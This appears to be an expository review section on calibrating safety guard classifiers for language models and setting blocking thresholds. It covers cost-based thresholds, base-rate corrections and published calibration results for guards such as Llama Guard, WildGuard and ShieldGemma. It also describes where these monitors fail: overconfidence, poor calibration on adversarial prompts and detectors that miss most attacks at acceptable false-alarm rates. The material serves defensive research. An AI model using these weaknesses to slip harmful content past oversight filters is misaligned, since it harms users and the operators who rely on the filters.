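*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold on an automatic toxicity score. For each prompt, a language model generates responses until one scores below the threshold. The researchers use human ratings to choose the threshold so that the human-rated toxicity of the accepted responses stays within a limit.

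Some methods control the average over the worst responses instead of over all responses. For example, a limit on average toxicity can apply to the worst 10% of responses, so that many harmless responses can't offset a few very toxic ones. These methods also aim for a high-confidence guarantee, in which the threshold meets the limit in at least 95% of calibration sets.

The experiment used 10,000 prompts and 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B. The researchers set the threshold on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, with limits between 0.15 and 0.35 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. The average toxicity of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of responses stayed within the limit. They repeated this with three automatic scores whose rank correlation with the reference ratings ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. A score that correlated more strongly with the ratings didn't make the limit more reliable,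 but the model needed to generate fewer responses to get an acceptable one.

The "human" ratings in this experiment came from a model, Detoxify, and the automatic scores came from versions of it that the researchers had retrained on biased data. The results show that the calculation works, but they don't establish that it would control what people find toxic. The same mathematics would apply to real ratings. The main version of the method becomes exact only as the number of prompts grows. Two other versions, which are more cautious, are valid for any number of prompts but require more responses. All three assume that the prompts are independent samples from one source, and Chen and colleagues state that the guarantee may not hold if the prompts change.

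Some newer methods drop that assumption. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which limits the long-run average loss without assumptions about the distribution of cases. The method becomes more cautious after losses and less cautious when there are none, so someone must observe the harm as it occurs.

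## Safety classifiers and the threshold for blocking

A learned constraint can also act as a filter while a system is in use. A guard model is a classifier that estimates the probability that a user's prompt or a chatbot's response is harmful, and the operator blocks anything above a chosen threshold. Most recent guard models are language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe". Engineers rescale the probabilities of these two words to add up to 1.

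### The threshold with the lowest cost

Suppose letting a harmful prompt through costs M, refusing a harmless one costs F, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a prompt is harmful with probability p, letting it through has an expected cost of pM and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a missed harm is as bad as 19 wrongful refusals, the threshold for blocking is a 1/20, or 5%, probability of harm. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the general case, in which correct decisions can also have losses.

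This derivation only works if p matches how often such prompts are harmful. Suppose a guard gives 1,000 prompts a 2% risk, but 100 of them are harmful. With a threshold of 5%, the operator lets all of them through, which is as bad as 1,900 wrongful refusals. Blocking them all would have caused only 900.

Instead of moving the threshold, engineers could change the mix of harmful and harmless examples in the training data. Elkan proves how large that change should be, but argues that it has little effect with several standard learning methods. It is usually better to train on the data as they are and apply the threshold to the resulting probabilities.

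In practice, researchers often choose thresholds without stating how bad they consider each kind of error. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared guard models at a threshold of 50%, partly because the share of harmful prompts in real use is often unknown. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the threshold that maximises the share of harmful texts caught plus the share of harmless texts let through. That threshold minimises the total harm from errors only if missing all the harmful texts would be as bad as blocking all the harmless ones. If one text in 1,000 is harmful, using it amounts to treating a missed harmful text as 999 times as bad as a blocked harmless one.

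### How base rates change the meaning of a score

A safety classifier that is calibrated on one mix of harmful and harmless prompts can be badly miscalibrated on another. Suppose 9% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones receive a particular score. The table applies these rates to 100,000 prompts.

| | 10% of prompts harmful | 0.1% of prompts harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with this score | 900 | 9 |
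| Harmless prompts with this score | 900 | 999 |
| Share that is harmful | 50% | 0.9% |

A safety classifier calibrated on the first mix of prompts gives these prompts a 50% risk of being harmful. In the second mix, prompts with the same score have about a 0.9% risk, although the classifier distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones as well as before.

The correction is easiest with odds, which are p/(1 − p). If the share of harmful prompts changes from π_old to π_new, then

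new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

In the example, the old odds are 1 and the correction factor is (1/999)/(1/9) = 1/111. An operator who wants to block at a true risk of 5% should therefore raise the threshold on the guard's old scale to 85%. Leaving it at 5% would block prompts with a true risk as low as 0.05%. Among prompts near that limit, the operator would refuse about 2,100 harmless ones for each harmful one.

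*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* applies the same correction to a classifier for social media posts when the share of unsafe posts rises from 20% to 35%. A post that the classifier scores at 50% then has a 68% chance of being unsafe, so the uncorrected classifier is too lenient.

The correction assumes that harmful and harmless prompts each look the same as before, and that the operator knows the new base rate. The guide cites a finding that 50 labelled examples from the new data can restore most of the lost calibration. But if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, 50 random examples have a 95% chance of containing no harmful prompts.

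### What researchers found in 2024

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 benchmarks. Three versions of Llama Guard, two versions of Aegis-Guard, and WildGuard can judge both prompts and responses. MD-Judge and two classifiers from the HarmBench project judge only responses.

The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard on prompts, and from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one of the HarmBench classifiers on responses. Many of the models were overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence, though Aegis-Guard and MD-Judge did not.

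Part of the measured error comes from the benchmarks' base rates. In one benchmark, 13% of the prompts were harmful, while two others contained only harmful prompts. Suppose a guard assigns a 70% risk to a group of prompts, and 70% of such prompts are harmful in ordinary use. On a benchmark with only harmful prompts, the guard would have an ECE of 30% for that group.

Calibration was much worse on adversarial prompts, which are altered to get past safety measures. The six models that judge prompts had an average ECE of 50.8% on these prompts, while all nine models averaged 20.3% on the responses to them. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial prompts differ more from the models' training data than the responses do.

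WildGuard had a reported ECE of 34.9% on adversarial prompts, despite an F1 score of 92.8%. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of blocked prompts that are harmful.) These figures are hard to reconcile with overconfidence, because an F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the decisions were wrong, and overconfidence can't produce an ECE higher than the error rate. Either WildGuard was strongly underconfident on these prompts, or the two figures come from different calculations.

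The guards' calibration also depended on which language model had written the response. For the first Llama Guard, the ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. Liu and colleagues think that training a guard on responses from a single model may cause this variation. However, each comparison used only 33 to 69 responses, divided among 15 bins, so much of the variation could be due to chance.

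They then tried three corrections. For temperature scaling, they fitted one temperature per guard on one benchmark and used it on all the others. Contextual calibration runs the guard on a blank input and divides its later predictions by the result. If a guard gives a blank prompt a 90% chance of being safe, the correction shifts every prediction towards "unsafe". Batch calibration divides by the average prediction over many unlabelled inputs instead of the prediction for a blank one. The table shows the ECE averaged over the guards.

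| Correction | Prompts | Responses | Adversarial prompts | Responses to adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 21.3% | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5% | 19.8% | 49.1% | 18.1% |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5% | 26.4% | 43.9% | 24.6% |
| Batch calibration | 25.7% | 21.4% | 54.2% | 17.9% |

No correction came close to solving the problem. Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts, where it helped five of the six guards. But it raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%, which made the average ECE slightly worse. Batch calibration fails when most prompts in a batch are harmful, because it treats the guard's correct predictions as a bias to remove. Temperature scaling worked better when Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on 100 examples from the same source as the test data.

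### Current guard models

Two evaluations from 2026 include newer guards. Lek and colleagues tested their own model, LLaDA-Guard, and 12 existing models on seven benchmarks. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested four guards and several general-purpose language models on about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven benchmarks. Hu's results for the guards leave out one benchmark about everyday morality. The table shows the larger versions of the guards that Lek and colleagues tested, except for ShieldGemma, for which it shows the version included in both evaluations.

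| Guard | ECE (Lek and colleagues) | ECE (Hu) | Harmless items blocked (Hu) | Harmful items missed (Hu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 15.5% | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 9.2% | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.8% | – | – | – |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | – | – | – |
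| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | – | – | – |
| Aegis 7B | – | 7.6% | 18.7% | 16.7% |

These errors are lower than most of those from 2024, but the guards haven't necessarily improved. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 14.5% on the ToxicChat benchmark in 2024 and 7.7% in the test by Lek and colleagues, although the guard hadn't changed. WildGuard's ECE fell from 19.8% to 8.0% on the same benchmark. Differences in how researchers run the guards and compute the error can therefore matter as much as differences between guards.

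Errors on particular benchmarks were also much larger than the averages suggest. Qwen3Guard's ECE ranged from 3% to 27%. Llama Guard 4 had a middling ECE but an average log loss of 1.69, compared with 0.69 for always answering 50%. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so this guard must have made some errors with extreme confidence.

Unlike the other classifiers, LLaDA-Guard estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then compares the two. Lek and colleagues convert this comparison into a probability by assuming that half of all texts are unsafe. If only one text in 1,000 is unsafe, a text that scores 99.9% has only a 50% chance of being unsafe. LLaDA-Guard's lead over the other classifiers is also tentative, because the researchers who built it ran the evaluation.

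One cause of miscalibration is that some guards classify the prompt when they should classify the response. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe responses with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. With the unsafe prompts, the share of responses flagged as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. It hardly changed for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses.

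Other recent work reports improvements in narrower settings. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to be more robust cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% on BeaverTails, a set of labelled responses. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of 23%. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates risk from a chatbot's word probabilities early in a response, and reports a lower ECE and Brier score than existing guards on nearly all its tests. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses a second model to estimate whether a guard's decision is right. On datasets outside its training data, even the best pairing of guard and second model had an ECE of 20.6%.

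All the guards in the table have public weights, so these results don't show how well calibrated the private classifiers of AI companies are.

### Errors near the threshold

Expected calibration error (ECE) gives every prediction the same weight, but only some errors change a decision. For example, two classifiers might each screen a million prompts with a blocking threshold of 5%. The first predicts a 3% risk for every prompt when the true risk is 1%. Its ECE is 2 percentage points, but it makes the same decisions as a classifier that predicts 1%. The second is perfectly calibrated except on 1,000 prompts, to which it assigns almost no risk even though 100 of them ask for help with a serious crime. Its ECE is at most 0.01 percentage points, but it lets all 100 through.

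With the usual bins, the expected calibration error (ECE) can't show whether a guard correctly distinguishes a prompt that is 95% likely to be safe from one that is 99.99% likely to be safe. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins, so both prompts fall into the top bin, which holds every prediction with a confidence above 93%.

Hu's results show that a low average error can hide a much higher error on harmful items. Among the five general-purpose models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7%, but it missed 54% of harmful items. Its error was 6% on harmless items and 31% on harmful ones.

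A small change in the threshold can also have a large effect. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use a language model's internal signals to identify adversarial prompts. For one detector and one type of attack, changing the threshold so that it blocked 7.6% of harmless prompts instead of 5.4% raised the share of attacks caught from 11% to 100%, because the attacks had nearly identical scores.

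Some guards give operators almost no choice of threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that answers directly with one that writes out its reasoning first. The direct guard had an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were practically 0 or 1. When limited to blocking 1% of harmless inputs, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

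### Rare, severe harms

The best threshold for blocking is lower for worse harms, and checking calibration near a lower threshold takes far more labels. The table uses invented penalties for errors on three kinds of request. The last column gives the number of prompts scoring near the threshold that people would have to label to find about 100 harmful ones, which is enough to estimate the true risk to within roughly a tenth of its value.

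| Request | Cost of a miss, in wrongful refusals | Threshold | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crude insult | 1 | 50% | 200 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 19 | 5% | 2,000 |
| Help with a mass attack | 9,999 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |

A calibration error also does more damage for the most severe harms. If prompts with a stated risk of 0.005% have a true risk of 1%, the operator lets them through, and the expected harm from each is about as bad as 100 wrongful refusals. The same error in a score for insults would be harmless.

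Few such labels exist because severe requests are rare and failures to block them tend to go unreported. People complain when a classifier blocks a harmless question, but someone who gets help with a crime has no reason to report it. The online textbook chapter *Cost-Sensitive Learning* adds that a model trained on unbalanced data may learn very little about the rare class, in which case even the best threshold helps little.

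The number of labelled violations also limits how low a miss rate conformal thresholds can guarantee, as it did for the alarm built from 25 stops. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that an operator who wants to guarantee a lower rate has to block everything.

Operators can make better use of a small labelling budget by labelling prompts that score near the threshold instead of a random sample of all traffic. But this won't reveal dangerous prompts that the guard scores as clearly safe. Those have to come from a separate source, such as expert testers or incident investigations.

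### Whether only the trade-off matters

Operators may not need probabilities to choose a threshold. They can try every threshold on labelled data, count the misses and false alarms, and choose the one whose errors do the least harm overall. Doubling the log-odds of every score would change a threshold of 5% to 0.28%, but the classifier would still block the same prompts.

The objection is right if the labelled data resemble the prompts the guard will receive. It also holds when an operator sends a fixed number of uncertain cases to human reviewers, because only the order of the scores matters then. In Hu's experiments, every general-purpose model had a lower error rate on the half of the items where it was most confident than on the full set. For Gemma-2-9B, the rate was 8% rather than 17%. Temperature scaling cut these models' ECE to between about a third and a sixth of its original value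 without changing any decisions.

A tuned threshold stops being the best one when the base rate moves. Hu measures the cost per item, in wrongful refusals, as

(1 − π) · (false-alarm rate) + π · λ · (miss rate),

where π is the share of harmful items and λ is the cost of a miss. With half the items harmful and λ = 1, WildGuard costs 0.12 and ShieldGemma 0.27. With one item in 1,000 harmful and λ = 100, WildGuard costs 0.14 and ShieldGemma 0.09. The guard that misses half of all harm is now the cheaper one, because it blocks fewer harmless items. These figures assume that the guards make the same errors on ordinary traffic as on Hu's benchmarks, some of which include harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous.

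The best threshold for a single guard shifts for the same reason. If the guard's scores are calibrated, the operator can calculate the new threshold from the odds formula. Otherwise, the operator can still find it by reweighting the old labelled data to match the new base rate and tuning the threshold again. This retuning uses the data to estimate the same probabilities near the threshold that calibration would have provided.

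Neither approach works when the prompts themselves change. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds that blocked 5% of harmless prompts from a curated dataset. On real users' harmless prompts, one detector blocked between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. A different share of harmful prompts can't explain the increase, because the false-alarm rate counts only harmless ones. Probabilities calibrated on the curated prompts would also have been wrong.

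New thresholds based on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average. Yet for the same detectors, the average chance that a random attack scored higher than a random harmless prompt was as high as 96%. A detector can therefore rank prompts well overall and still miss most attacks at a false alarm rate an operator can accept.

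Calibration also matters when an operator combines a guard's score with other evidence. Suppose a guard assigns a prompt a 0.5% risk, and the user's account shows a pattern that is 20 times as common among people who send harmful prompts. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds rise from 1/199 to 20/199. The risk is then about 9%, so an operator with a 5% threshold should block the prompt.

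If the guard's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, it gives the same prompt a risk of 0.0025%. The account evidence raises this to 0.05%, still below the guard's tuned threshold of 0.28%, so the prompt gets through. Tuning the threshold corrected the decisions based on the guard's score alone, but the score still has too much weight when combined with other evidence. The operator could instead train a new classifier on the guard's score and the account history, but that requires labelled examples that include both.
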